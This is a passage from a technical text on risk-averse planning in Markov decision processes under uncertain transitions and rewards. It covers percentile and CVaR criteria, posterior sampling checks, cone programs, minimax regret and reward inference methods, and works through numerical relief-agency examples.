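Even with the correct posterior, a planner can misestimate its tail when working from a finite sample. With 50 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, a union bound over all 250 state-action pairs requires the 0.0002 quantile at each pair, and only about one draw in 5,000 falls below that level. Petrik and Russell, who took 1,000 draws per pair, assume that sampling error is negligible and omit the finite-sample analysis as simple but tedious. Behzadian and colleagues leave that analysis for future work.

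In the 250-pair problem, the most cautious estimate from 1,000 draws is the lowest draw, which has only an 18% chance of falling at or below the 0.0002 quantile. To raise that chance to 95%, the planner needs about 15,000 draws for one pair, or about 43,000 for all 250 pairs to meet the condition together, by another union bound.

A planner who wants a lower bound for one policy needs only the 0.001 quantile at the 50 state-action pairs that the policy uses. On average, the lowest of 1,000 draws has about 0.1% of the posterior below it, so the failure probabilities at those pairs would add up to about 5% if the planner had fixed the policy in advance. But the planner chooses the action with the highest estimated quantile in each state, which favors actions whose lowest draw happens to be too high.

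Suppose all five actions in a state are equally good and their estimates have independent errors. The highest estimate then exceeds the true quantile by an average of 1.16 standard errors. If this happens in every state and γ is 0.9, the excess builds up to 11.6 standard errors in the value function. More draws reduce the standard error, but the bias stays positive.

Comparing whole policies on one set of draws has the same effect. Suppose 20 policies have independent returns, each with a standard normal posterior, so that every true 5% floor is −1.645. A planner estimates each floor from 100 draws and reports the highest. The reported floor averages about −1.25, and the chosen policy's return falls below it about 10% of the time. Real policies often share most of their decisions, which makes their errors similar and the bias smaller, but an optimizer may search through millions of policies,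 which can make the bias larger.

Lobo and colleagues found similar trends on their training and test models, so selection probably did not cause their ranking. However, their smallest test set had only about five models below the 5% quantile.

### A check with 59 fresh draws

Once the policy is fixed, the planner can replace the many extreme quantiles with a single moderate one.

1. Draw 59 new models from the posterior, independently of everything used to choose the policy.
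2. Compute the policy's return under each model.
3. Report the lowest return as the floor.

The floor is the lowest of the policy's returns in 59 models newly drawn from the posterior. It is above the policy's true 5% quantile only if all 59 returns are, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So there is about a 95% chance that the new draws give a floor that holds with at least 95% posterior probability. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of states, because each model gives one return. For 50 states, computing the floor means solving 59 small systems of linear equations.

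The result is cautious. When returns are normal, the lowest of 59 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, while the true quantile is 1.645 below. With 1,000 fresh draws, a planner can report the 39th-lowest return with the same 95% confidence, which is typically only 1.76 standard deviations below the mean.

If the planner cares only about the overall chance of failure, fewer than 59 draws are enough. Under the posterior, the true model is like one more independent draw, so with 59 draws its return is equally likely to take any of the 60 ranks and has a 1/60, or 1.7%, probability of being the lowest. With 19 fresh draws, that probability is 1/20, the 5% that the planner allowed. This 5% is an average over possible sets of draws, whereas the 59-draw rule also limits how often a set has a failure probability above 5%.

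The rule holds only if the planner uses the new draws once. A planner who dislikes the result and draws another 59 is selecting again. To check ten policies on the same fresh draws and report the best floor, the planner needs 104 draws, because each policy's check can have at most a 0.5% chance of failing. The draws must also be independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to sample from complicated posteriors, produces draws that resemble the ones before them, so 59 consecutive draws count as fewer than 59 independent ones.

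The check certifies how a fixed policy performs under the posterior, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is accurate. Fresh draws come from the same posterior as the old ones, so they have the same errors. In the warehouse with the borrowed prior, a check with many thousands of draws would return the floor of 0.71 again. Only new data or a better model could reveal the error.

### A different policy

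A floor fitted to one policy does not carry over to another. In the five-draw example, the express order gave low stock a floor of 14.23. If the express supplier closes and the agency returns to standard orders, the figure becomes 13.88, even before counting the change's effect on the values of the other states. The drop could be much larger with an order the optimizer rejected because its outcome was very uncertain.

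A credible region covers all policies at once, so a planner can reuse it to compute a valid floor for the new policy. A ball from RSVF, the guess-and-check method, is unsafe to reuse because its theorem covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. With the quantile method, the planner can rerun the updates with the new policy's actions held fixed. With any method, the planner can make a fresh check. Each option gives a separate guarantee for a policy chosen without further information about the true model.

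Separate guarantees are not enough when the later choice uses such information. Suppose headquarters publishes floors for 20 policies, and each floor fails under a different 5% of the models. Each floor holds with 95% probability, but whichever model is true, one of the floors fails. A local manager who knows something about the donors, or a supplier with an interest in the outcome, could steer the choice toward the policy whose floor fails. A simultaneous guarantee rules this out with at least 95% probability.

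The guarantee needs a larger margin when it must cover more policies. If returns are normal, a union bound over ten policies raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.58 standard deviations of each policy's return. Covering all 2²⁰ policies of a problem with 20 states and two actions raises it to about 5.3. No realistic number of draws could estimate a quantile that extreme, so the 5.3 figure relies entirely on the normal approximation.

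Two separate floors also don't establish which policy is better. Suppose policy A's return has posterior mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and policy B's has mean 9 and standard deviation 1. B has the higher 95% floor, 7.4 against 6.7, but if the returns are independent and normal, A is better with probability 67%. To compare the policies, the planner should evaluate both under the same posterior draws and examine the distribution of the difference in returns. Simultaneous upper and lower bounds would also support a comparison, but they would usually be much wider.

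Regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible under the true model, raises a further difficulty because the best policy depends on the unknown model. A lower bound on the chosen policy's return doesn't limit how well other policies might do. A set that contains the true model with high probability solves this by bounding every policy's return from both sides. With posterior draws, the planner can instead find the best return in each drawn model and subtract the chosen policy's return in that model. The largest of 59 regrets computed from fresh draws is at or above the 95% quantile of regret with about 95% probability.

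### Losses below the floor

Suppose a policy returns 10 under models that carry 97% of the posterior probability. Under the remaining 3%, the donor network collapses and the policy returns −200. At δ = 0.05, the VaR is 10, because the disaster fits inside the 5% allowance. CVaR, the mean return over the worst 5% of models, includes the disaster:

(0.03 × (−200) + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = −116

A safer policy that returns 9 under every model has a VaR and a CVaR of 9. The percentile criterion selects the risky policy because its guaranteed return is one unit higher. Even a planner who maximizes the mean would reject the risky policy, since its mean return is 3.7.

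A 95% credible region may leave out the same models, because an L1 ball around the posterior mean drops the farthest 5% of draws, which probably include the models in which donations collapse. The robust planner then also computes a floor close to 10.

Dividing δ among the states can give some accidental protection. If α is 0.001 at each state and the collapse affects transitions from a single state, the quantile at that state will reflect a disaster with a 3% probability, because 3% is far above 0.1%. Dividing δ is also the most conservative part of the method, and a planner who removes that conservatism by estimating the 5% quantile of the whole return loses the protection too.

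The fresh check behaves similarly. With 59 draws, there is an 83% chance that at least one shows the disaster, which makes the reported floor −200. With 1,000 draws, about 30 show it, but the planner reports the 39th-lowest return, which is 10 in about 94% of cases. The larger check estimates the quantile better, so its reported floor is more likely to leave out the disaster. The planner can avoid this by also reporting the average of the lowest 5% of returns, which estimates the CVaR, and by looking at the models that produced those returns.

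Planning with CVaR accounts for severity when choosing a policy, but the result depends on the part of the posterior that the data constrain least. If donations collapse in 3% of periods, a ten-period log has a 74% chance of containing no collapse, so the prior largely determines the modeled probability and severity of a collapse. If the agency can name a specific disaster, it can compute the policy's return under a model of that disaster and report the return beside the floor, whatever probability the posterior assigns to that model.

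## What changes when the uncertainty is about rewards?

When only the rewards are uncertain, a policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the planner can compute the weights exactly from the known transition probabilities. The floor then depends on the distribution of that one sum, so the planner does not have to divide δ among the states. If the posterior is normal, a standard convex solver can find the best policy. The relief agency would be in this position if it had long records of demand and deliveries but did not know how much harm a shortage does.

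### The return as a weighted sum

For a given policy, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers form the occupancy vector x. Each visit earns r(s, a), so the return is the inner product

ρ = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = x·r

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state the same formula as an integral. The entries of x sum to 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 every policy distributes a total of ten discounted visits.

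Suppose the warehouse starts with stock, and a standard order in every period leaves it empty in the next period with probability 0.2. It is stocked in the first period and empty, on average, in 20% of the other nine, so the occupancy is 8.2 for stocked and 1.8 for empty. If a stocked period is worth 1 and an empty one −h, the return is 8.2 − 1.8h. If the posterior for the harm h is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the return has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 3.6, and its 95% floor is −6.7.

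A larger order reduces the probability of an empty warehouse to 0.05, but extra storage costs reduce the value of a stocked period to 0.1. The occupancies become 9.55 and 0.45. The mean return falls to −1.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.9 and the floor rises to −2.8. The larger order has the better floor because it leads to fewer visits to the state with the uncertain reward.

When the rewards are uncertain, the occupancy vector multiplies them, as the value function multiplied the uncertain transitions. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example from Lobo and colleagues, the planner knew the rewards, and the return was their inner product with an uncertain transition vector. In longer problems, the value function replaced those rewards and gave a separate inequality at each state. The occupancy vector multiplies all the uncertain rewards at once, so the highest floor for a policy is VaR_δ[x·r̃],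 at the full level δ.

The relief convoy was already an example of this. It moves on whether or not it delivers, so only the expected reward at each stop was uncertain. Its occupancy vector x has a 1 for each stop, so the quantile of x·r̃ gives its true floor directly.

### Delage and Mannor's program

Finding the best policy still means comparing all possible occupancy vectors. A vector x with no negative entries is the occupancy vector of some policy exactly when the visits to every state s′ balance:

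Σ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The left sum is over actions, the right sum is over states and actions, and p₀ is the initial distribution. In the warehouse, the 1.8 visits to the empty state equal 0.9 × 0.2 × 10. These conditions are linear in x, and the solution gives the planner a policy: in state s, take action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

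Now suppose the posterior for the reward vector is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ. The return x·r̃ is a sum of jointly normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). The highest floor is the δ-quantile of this distribution, so the percentile criterion becomes

maximize μ·x − z √(xᵀΣx)

over all vectors x that satisfy the balance conditions, where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is the result of Delage and Mannor. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x, so the planner can replace it with a new variable t and require this length to be at most t. A problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and a limit on a length like this one is a second-order cone program. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, note that commercial solvers such as Gurobi and MOSEK handle such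 programs efficiently. With 20 states and two actions, the program has 41 variables, whereas a direct search would have to compare more than a million deterministic policies.

The program is convex only if δ is at most one half. For larger δ, z is negative, and the objective favors policies with a larger standard deviation.

Value iteration cannot solve the program, because the square root links the rewards of different states. A policy that already depends heavily on one uncertain reward gains less from depending on it further. The best policy may therefore randomize. Each corner of the set of occupancy vectors corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, but this objective can have its maximum in the interior.

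The program also assumes the planner learns nothing about the rewards while acting. An agency that could measure the harm after its first shortage might do better with a policy that depends on the measurement.

### A credible ellipsoid gives the same program

Delage and Mannor's published result ends with the cone program for the percentile criterion. Comparing that program with a credible region requires a further derivation from it, which is not in their paper. The formulas are the same as for a single transition vector, but they now apply to the whole return.

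Let the planner take the worst case over the ellipsoid of all r with (r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) ≤ c². The lowest return of a policy over this ellipsoid is

μ·x − c √(xᵀΣx)

Robust planning therefore solves the same cone program with c in place of z. With ten reward parameters, a 95% credible ellipsoid has a radius of 4.28, the same as for a transition vector with 11 states. The percentile criterion requires a radius of only 1.645.

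The difference can change which policy is chosen. Suppose the agency runs one of ten relief programs in each period, and the benefit of each program is an independent, normally distributed parameter. Policy A always runs a new program, whose benefit per period has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Policy B always runs a familiar one, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.03. At γ = 0.9, A's return has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and B's has mean 7 and standard deviation 0.3. The table lists both policies' scores under several rules, all of which reduce to the same optimization problem when the posterior is normal.

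| Rule | Multiplier | Equivalent δ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Average of the mean and the 5% quantile | 0.82 | 0.21 | 8.36 | 6.75 |
| Percentile criterion, δ = 0.05 | 1.645 | 0.05 | 6.71 | 6.51 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.06 | 0.02 | 5.87 | 6.38 |
| Worst case over the 95% credible ellipsoid | 4.28 | 0.00001 | 1.44 | 5.72 |

The percentile criterion selects A, but the credible region selects B. B's robust floor of 5.72 holds with a posterior probability of about 99.999%, although the planner asked for only 95%.

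How much this matters depends on what the agency values. The loss is small by the percentile criterion, since B's true 95% floor is 6.51, only 0.20 below A's, but the loss in mean return is 3. The example is also close to the point where the preference changes, because A has the higher floor only when δ is above about 0.04. An agency that uses CVaR at the same 5% would also choose B.

Randomizing narrows but does not close the gap. Under the percentile criterion, the best mixture of A and B runs the new program about 33% of the time and has a floor of 6.86. Under the credible region, the best mixture runs it about 8% of the time. The mean returns of the two mixtures are 7.98 and 7.23, respectively.

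The credible multiplier also depends on how many parameters the planner includes. Suppose the reward model has 90 more parameters that do not affect the return of any policy. A credible ellipsoid for all 100 has a radius of 11.2, which gives floors of −12.3 for A and 3.7 for B. The percentile multiplier stays at 1.645 because it applies to the return, not to the parameters. A planner could remove the irrelevant parameters first, but might not recognize parameters that matter only slightly.

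Ruan and colleagues published a related equivalence for a planner who is unsure of the reward distribution itself. They consider all distributions within a Wasserstein distance θ of a reference distribution, where the distance is the smallest average amount that reward vectors must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under the percentile criterion, planning for the worst of these distributions is the same as planning with the reference distribution at an adjusted risk level. In the normal case, a credible ellipsoid similarly changes δ from 0.05 to 0.00001.

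Ruan and colleagues show that if the planner instead maximizes the worst-case mean, ambiguity subtracts θ times a norm of x from the mean. With ordinary distance between reward vectors, this norm is the length of x. The penalty is then larger for policies that concentrate their visits, even if the rewards they concentrate on are well known. If the planner measures distance in posterior standard deviations, the penalty becomes θ√(xᵀΣx), and the problem is again the cone program, with θ as its multiplier.

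### Reading the set as a list of hypotheses

An ambiguity set for transitions is mostly a computational device, but people may care which vectors are in an ambiguity set for rewards. Each reward vector is a hypothesis about what is worth achieving, such as how bad a shortage of medicine is compared with a shortage of blankets. A set that is just large enough for the percentile criterion does not show that the data support the vectors inside it or rule out the vectors outside it, though an analyst could easily read it that way.

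The sufficient ellipsoid has radius 1.645. For any policy fixed in advance, the worst-case return over this ellipsoid is a lower bound on the true return with 95% posterior probability. With ten parameters, however, the ellipsoid contains only about 1.2% of the posterior probability, so the true reward vector almost certainly lies outside it. In ten dimensions, half of all posterior draws lie more than 3.06 standard deviations from the mean. Most people would call a hypothesis an excellent match to the posterior if it put each of the ten benefits 0.6 standard deviations from its mean. The ellipsoid excludes that hypothesis because it is 1.9 standard deviations from the center.

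Leaving it out does no harm because a policy's floor fails only when the reward vector is bad for that policy. If all ten benefits were 0.6 standard deviations above their means, every policy would earn more than expected. Policy A's floor comes from a single vector, the worst one for A in the ellipsoid, which reduces the new program's benefit from 1 to 0.67 and leaves the other nine at their means.

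Membership in the set also doesn't show that a reward vector is plausible. Occupancy vectors have no negative entries, so a planner can add any reward vector that is at least as high in every entry as one already in the set without changing any policy's worst-case return. The planner could, for example, add a hypothesis that every program is a thousand times as beneficial as the data suggest. Adding a weighted average of two members also leaves every worst-case return unchanged, because the return is linear in the rewards. Suppose half of the experts consulted put the harm of a shortage close to 1 and the other half put it close to 9. A set containing both values can also contain 5, even though no expert believes that value.

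With a normal posterior, every reward vector in the sufficient ellipsoid has a higher posterior density than any vector outside it. This is because the ellipsoid's shape matches the density, and the guarantee does not imply it. For a single policy x, the half-space of all r with x·r at or above the policy's floor is also sufficient. It holds 95% of the posterior probability but includes vectors arbitrarily far from the data.

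When the rewards are uncertain, Gupta's posterior guarantee can cover the whole return rather than one state at a time, because the return is linear in the rewards. But the guarantee concerns decisions and does not establish how probable the set's members are. An agency that wants to know which views of the harm remain credible needs a credible region, which requires the larger radius. It can keep one set for planning and another for reporting what it believes.

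### Posteriors that are not normal

The weighted sum x·r is exact for any posterior. However, Ruan and colleagues point out that the cone program fails for general distributions, for which the problem remains NP-hard.

A floor computed from only the mean and standard deviation can be far too high or far too low. Suppose A's return has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 but takes only two values. If the lower value has a probability of 10%, the values are 10.67 and 4.00, and the true 95% floor is 4.00. If the lower value has a probability of 4%, the values are 10.41 and 0.20, and the true floor is 10.41. The normal formula gives 6.71 in both cases. In the first case, it leads the agency to choose A, although B's floor of 6.51 is much higher than A's true floor of 4.00.

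The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits this error. If the mean and covariance are correct, a floor 1.645 standard deviations below the mean fails with a probability of at most 27%, whatever the shape of the posterior. Reducing that limit to 5% takes a multiplier of 4.36. The credible multiplier, which is the radius of the 95% normal credible ellipsoid, is almost as large for ten parameters, at 4.28, and limits the failure probability to 5.2%. For 11 or more parameters, it exceeds 4.36. With about ten parameters, the extra margin that looks wasteful under a normal posterior is therefore about what a planner would need without knowing the posterior's shape. An agency that doubts the normal model could reasonably choose B for this reason, though it would do better to state the doubt and set the multiplier directly than to let the number of parameters determine it.

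Posteriors with several peaks also make it harder to search for a policy. With a normal posterior, the floor of a mixture of two policies is never below the lower of their two floors, but this can fail when the posterior has several peaks. For the two-depot agency, ordering ambitiously in the north and cautiously in the south had a floor of 9, and so did the reverse. If the agency chooses between these plans by a coin toss, an unreliable supplier at either depot reduces the expected return to 6.5. The probability that one of the suppliers is unreliable is 8%, so the floor falls to that value. A solver that improves a policy by small steps can stop at one of these plans without finding a better one elsewhere.

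One response is to replace the quantile with a criterion that is easier to optimize, such as CVaR. When the planner mixes two policies, the mixture's CVaR is never below the lower of their two scores, whatever the posterior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe Chen and Bowling's k-of-N criterion, which scores a policy by its average return under the k worst of N models drawn from the posterior. The planner can treat this as a game against an opponent who picks the k models, and use an iterative method, counterfactual regret minimization, to approximate the solution to any desired accuracy. With suitable k and N, the criterion approximates CVaR or the worst case. It applies to general posteriors, though the published guarantee covers problems with a fixed number of periods and no discounting.

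Averages over the tail, such as CVaR, can be hard to estimate when the tail is heavy. Ruan and colleagues tested this with two actions whose rewards followed Student's t distributions with two to four degrees of freedom, where the second action was better by a fixed amount. A planner used 1,000 samples for each action to pick the one with the higher estimated VaR or CVaR at the 10% level. The planner picked the better action more often with VaR than with CVaR, and the difference was large when the tails were heaviest. A Bayesian planner can often draw many more samples from the posterior, which reduces the sampling error, but the estimate still depends on the assumed tail.

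### Rewards without a fixed scale or zero

Many methods infer rewards from people's choices. Choices between plans identify the rewards only up to scale and shift, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves a person's preferences unchanged. But the percentile criterion compares returns across hypotheses, so it needs a common scale.

Suppose two reward hypotheses remain. Under the first, with probability 92%, policy A returns 10 and policy B returns 8. Under the second, with probability 8%, A returns 2 and B returns 4. At δ = 0.05 the floors are 2 for A and 4 for B, so the agency chooses B. Now add 2 to every reward under the second hypothesis. At γ = 0.9 this raises both returns by 20, to 22 and 24. The shift doesn't change the preferences that the hypothesis represents, since B still returns 2 more than A. But the floors are now 10 for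 A and 8 for B, so the agency chooses A.

An arbitrary zero can also affect the normal program. In the example with ten relief programs, suppose the common zero point has a standard deviation of 1 per period, independent of the other uncertainty. Every policy has ten discounted visits, so this adds 100 to the variance of each return. The standard deviations become 10.2 for A and 10.0 for B. The worst cases over the credible ellipsoid are now −33.6 and −35.8, so the robust planner switches to A, the riskier policy, even though the added uncertainty is irrelevant to the choice.

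Measuring each policy's return relative to a baseline policy's return cancels any constant added to all the rewards. If x is the policy's occupancy vector and x₀ is the baseline's, the improvement is (x − x₀)·r, and the entries of x − x₀ sum to zero. With a normal posterior, maximizing the floor on this improvement is still a cone program.

The choice then depends on the baseline. Suppose B is the agency's current policy. The improvement from switching to A has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.02, so its 95% floor is −0.33. Keeping B guarantees an improvement of zero, so the agency keeps B, even though A has the higher floor on return. The agency has to decide whether to promise a level of return or an improvement on its current policy.

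A baseline does not fix the scale. To fix it, the planner can set the difference between two reference outcomes to 1 under every hypothesis, provided that every hypothesis ranks them the same way. Dividing by an uncertain difference usually makes the posterior non-normal, so the cone program becomes an approximation. The probability that one policy beats another does not depend on how the scale is set, because a positive scale factor cannot change the sign of the improvement. In the example, A beats B with probability 93%, whatever the units and the zero point.

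### Uncertain transitions as well

If the transitions are also uncertain, a policy's occupancy vector x(P) depends on the unknown transition model P, and its return is x(P)·r. The balance conditions therefore no longer define a fixed set of occupancy vectors for the planner to choose from. The return is still linear in the rewards r for each fixed P, but it is not linear in P or in P and r jointly.

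For a fixed policy, when both errors are small, the error in the return is, to first order, roughly the reward error weighted by the mean model's occupancies plus the transition error from the expansion behind Delage and Mannor's approximation. If the two posteriors are independent, the variances of these terms add. Suppose the mean return is 10 and each source contributes a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is then 2.83, and the approximate 95% floor is 5.3. Reserving half of δ for each source and adding the two worst cases gives a floor of only 2.2. Like the separate floors at the convoy's stops, this method combines errors that are unlikely to be large at the same time.

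Ruan and colleagues extend their model to uncertain transitions when the planner considers only deterministic policies. The program then needs integer variables as well as cone constraints, so it loses the computational advantage of the reward-only case. In the mixed-integer programs of Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, each scenario can pair a cost vector with a transition model, which preserves any dependence between them. This dependence can matter when the agency learns about costs and transitions from the same few shortages.

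The check with 59 fresh draws works without change, because each joint draw of rewards and transitions gives one return. When only the rewards are uncertain, the check takes less computation, because the planner computes the occupancy vector once and each of the 59 returns is then a single inner product. All the reward draws must share a common scale and zero point, but the posterior does not have to be normal.

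## How have planners used posterior samples of rewards?

Most published methods for uncertain rewards optimize either the worst case over a set of reward vectors or the average over the posterior draws in which a policy does worst, rather than a quantile of the return. The set can come from posterior samples, user-supplied bounds, or a confidence region. Each method also needs a way to compare returns across reward hypotheses, because people's choices do not determine the zero or the scale of the rewards.

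### Minimax regret over a set of rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, work without a posterior. In their experiments, the planner knows a lower and an upper bound for each reward, and every reward vector within the bounds counts as possible. (The method also accepts other linear constraints.) The planner then looks for the occupancy vector x with the smallest worst-case regret:

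min over x of max over r in ℛ of [ max over y of y·r − x·r ]

Here ℛ is the set of possible reward vectors, and y ranges over the occupancy vectors of all policies. The reference point for each reward vector is the best return possible under that vector, so a constant added to all its rewards cancels out.

In the previous section's example, A returned 10 and B returned 8 under the first hypothesis, while A returned 2 and B returned 4 under the second. If no other policy does better, each policy has a regret of 2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and an even mixture has a regret of 1 under both. Adding 20 to both returns under the second hypothesis reversed the ranking of the policies' worst-case returns, but it doesn't change these regrets. Multiplying the second hypothesis's rewards by ten does change them, and the mixture with the smallest maximum regret would then run A only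 one time in eleven. The hypotheses' probabilities of 92% and 8% don't affect which mixture minimizes the maximum regret.

Regan and Boutilier build up a list of reward vectors. They can't use value iteration, because it would let the opponent choose a different reward vector at every step.

1. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the vectors on the list.
2. A mixed-integer program finds the vector in the whole set that gives this policy the largest regret.
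3. If that regret is larger than the linear program's value, the planner adds the vector to the list and repeats.

The mixed-integer program has a binary variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method suits only small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the approximation gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret, so it can understate the possible loss.

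The planner can then reduce the regret by asking the user whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current range. Decision analysts can turn this question into a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, which also provides a scale. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing the reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies the width of each range by the discounted number of visits that the current policy, or the opponent's policy, makes to that state and action, and picks the reward with the largest product.

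They tested both on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the visit-weighted rule, the planner could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges still had 68% of their original total length. The widest-range rule cut the total to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. A planner can thus settle on a policy while most of the rewards remain nearly as uncertain as before, and a credible region for the full reward vector would still reflect that uncertainty.

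Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile criterion offers no bound on performance, though it does give a lower bound on the return. It gives no upper bound on regret, whereas their method does whenever the set contains the true reward vector.

### Worst cases over sampled rewards

People usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but never considers lava, which the robot later encounters.

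The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass or lava cells on a route. Let φ be the feature counts that the robot would produce in the training environment if it followed the written reward. The posterior for the true weights w is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over the other reward functions that the designer could have written. No route in the training environment touches lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero in both the numerator and Z(w). The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, however carefully the designer set the other weights.

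Maximizing the expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as using only the posterior mean. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) does this for simplicity and acknowledges the drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weight vectors from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. If some samples give lava a very low reward, the robot goes around it.

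A planner can take the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one sample gives sand a reward of −9 and swamp −1, while another gives sand −1 and swamp −9. A route through one cell of each earns −10 under both samples, so its worst case as a whole is −10. Taking the worst case at each step gives −18, because it combines the sand reward from the first sample with the swamp reward from the second.

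Even so, the separate version was substantially more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests. They suspect this was because their sampling was approximate. The whole-route version guards against every dangerous terrain only if a single sample gives all of them bad values. If five terrains were each dangerous in 10% of samples, independently, only one sample in 100,000 would make all five dangerous. The separate version only needs each terrain to have a bad value in at least one sample. On this explanation, its extra caution made up for a poor sample of the posterior, but a planner with accurate samples would give up reward for caution it didn't need.

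Planning for the worst case over samples also becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows, because the confidence level is not fixed. For a route chosen in advance, the true reward falls below the lowest of 19 sampled rewards with probability 5%, and below the lowest of 999 with probability 0.1%. Both probabilities are higher if the same samples are used to choose the route. These bounds do not require the samples to surround the true weights. With a normal posterior over 50 weights, the convex hull of a million samples would contain less than 1% of the posterior probability.

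The zero point matters here too. Suppose the planner shifts the features so that action 2 has a reward of zero under every sample. Action 1 then has a negative worst case if even one sample ranks it below action 2, so the planner almost always chooses action 2. Shifting the features to put action 1 at zero would have the opposite effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points:

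- The initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
- The average feature counts from the training environment, which make it try to repeat what it would have done there.
- A normalizing constant for each sample, which compares a route with the other routes available under the same weights.

The training counts worked best, probably because the test maps, which were 5% lava, had dirt and grass in nearly the same proportions as the training maps.

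In the main experiment, the robot entered lava much less often with this method than when it followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer a linear reward over the raw measurements from behavior based on the labels, which are a nonlinear function of those measurements. The experiment measured only how often the robot entered lava, not what the robot lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

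### A linear program for the tail average

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaces the return under the single worst sample with the average return over the worst share of samples, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Its method, BROIL, maximizes a weighted combination of the mean return and the CVaR. The weight λ on the mean ranges from 0, where only the CVaR counts, to 1, where only the mean does.

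With N posterior draws r₁, …, r_N and their mean r̄, the planner solves

maximize λ x·r̄ + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/(δN)) Σ zᵢ ]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − x·rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every draw, and to the balance conditions for x. The variable zᵢ is the amount by which the return under draw i falls short of σ. Raising σ by one unit adds one unit to the bracket, but it also raises the shortfall of every draw below σ. The increase pays until a share δ of the draws lies below, so σ settles at the δ-quantile and the bracket equals the CVaR. (The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term. With that sign the objective could grow without limit.)

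All the constraints are linear, so the problem avoids the difficulty of optimizing a quantile, and the posterior doesn't have to be normal. Solving a problem with 3,600 states took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. That time excludes sampling from the posterior, which can take longer because each sampled reward requires solving an MDP.

The first test was a machine replacement problem with four states. Doing nothing had a low expected cost but a heavy tail that grew as the machine aged. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions and estimated the tail from the worst 1%, which was only 20 draws. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced any parts. At λ = 0 it randomized in the second and third states and always replaced parts in the fourth. At intermediate values of λ, it gave up a little mean return for a large improvement in CVaR.

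The second test used a grid with white and red cells and one demonstration, which stayed on white. The planner could maximize either the return or the improvement over the demonstrator's return under the same reward draw. At λ = 0, the policy optimized for return took a shortcut through a red cell, because some draws penalized white cells too. Those draws also lowered the demonstrator's return, so they mattered less for the improvement, and the policy optimized for improvement avoided red completely.

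Subtracting the demonstrator's return gives returns under different reward samples a common zero point but not a common scale. Brown and colleagues set the scale by giving every sampled weight vector a length of 1. This convention can affect the tail of the return distribution. If a vector puts most of its weight on a feature that no policy can change, little weight is left for the other features, so its returns hardly differ between policies.

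### A tail that changes with the policy

Suppose the relief agency has four equally likely reward draws and can send medicine, blankets or half of each. With δ = 0.25, the tail is one draw.

| Draw | Medicine only | Blankets only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| CVaR | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The second draw determines the CVaR of sending only medicine, and the first determines the CVaR of sending only blankets. An even split does equally well under both draws. The linear program's solution is the even split for λ below 8/9 and medicine alone for λ above 8/9.

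The CVaR equals the worst case over all weighted averages of the draws in which no draw has a weight above 1/(δN), because the worst case puts as much weight as possible on the draws with the lowest returns. This set of averages is the same for every policy, but its worst member depends on the policy, so the planner does not have to decide in advance which draws are pessimistic.

With a normal posterior, the set implied by a tail average is an ellipsoid of radius 2.06 at δ = 0.05, for any number of reward parameters. A credible region for ten parameters has radius 4.28. A tail average therefore avoids most of the credible region's excess size, and the planner never has to construct the set.

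### Following the tail by gradient steps

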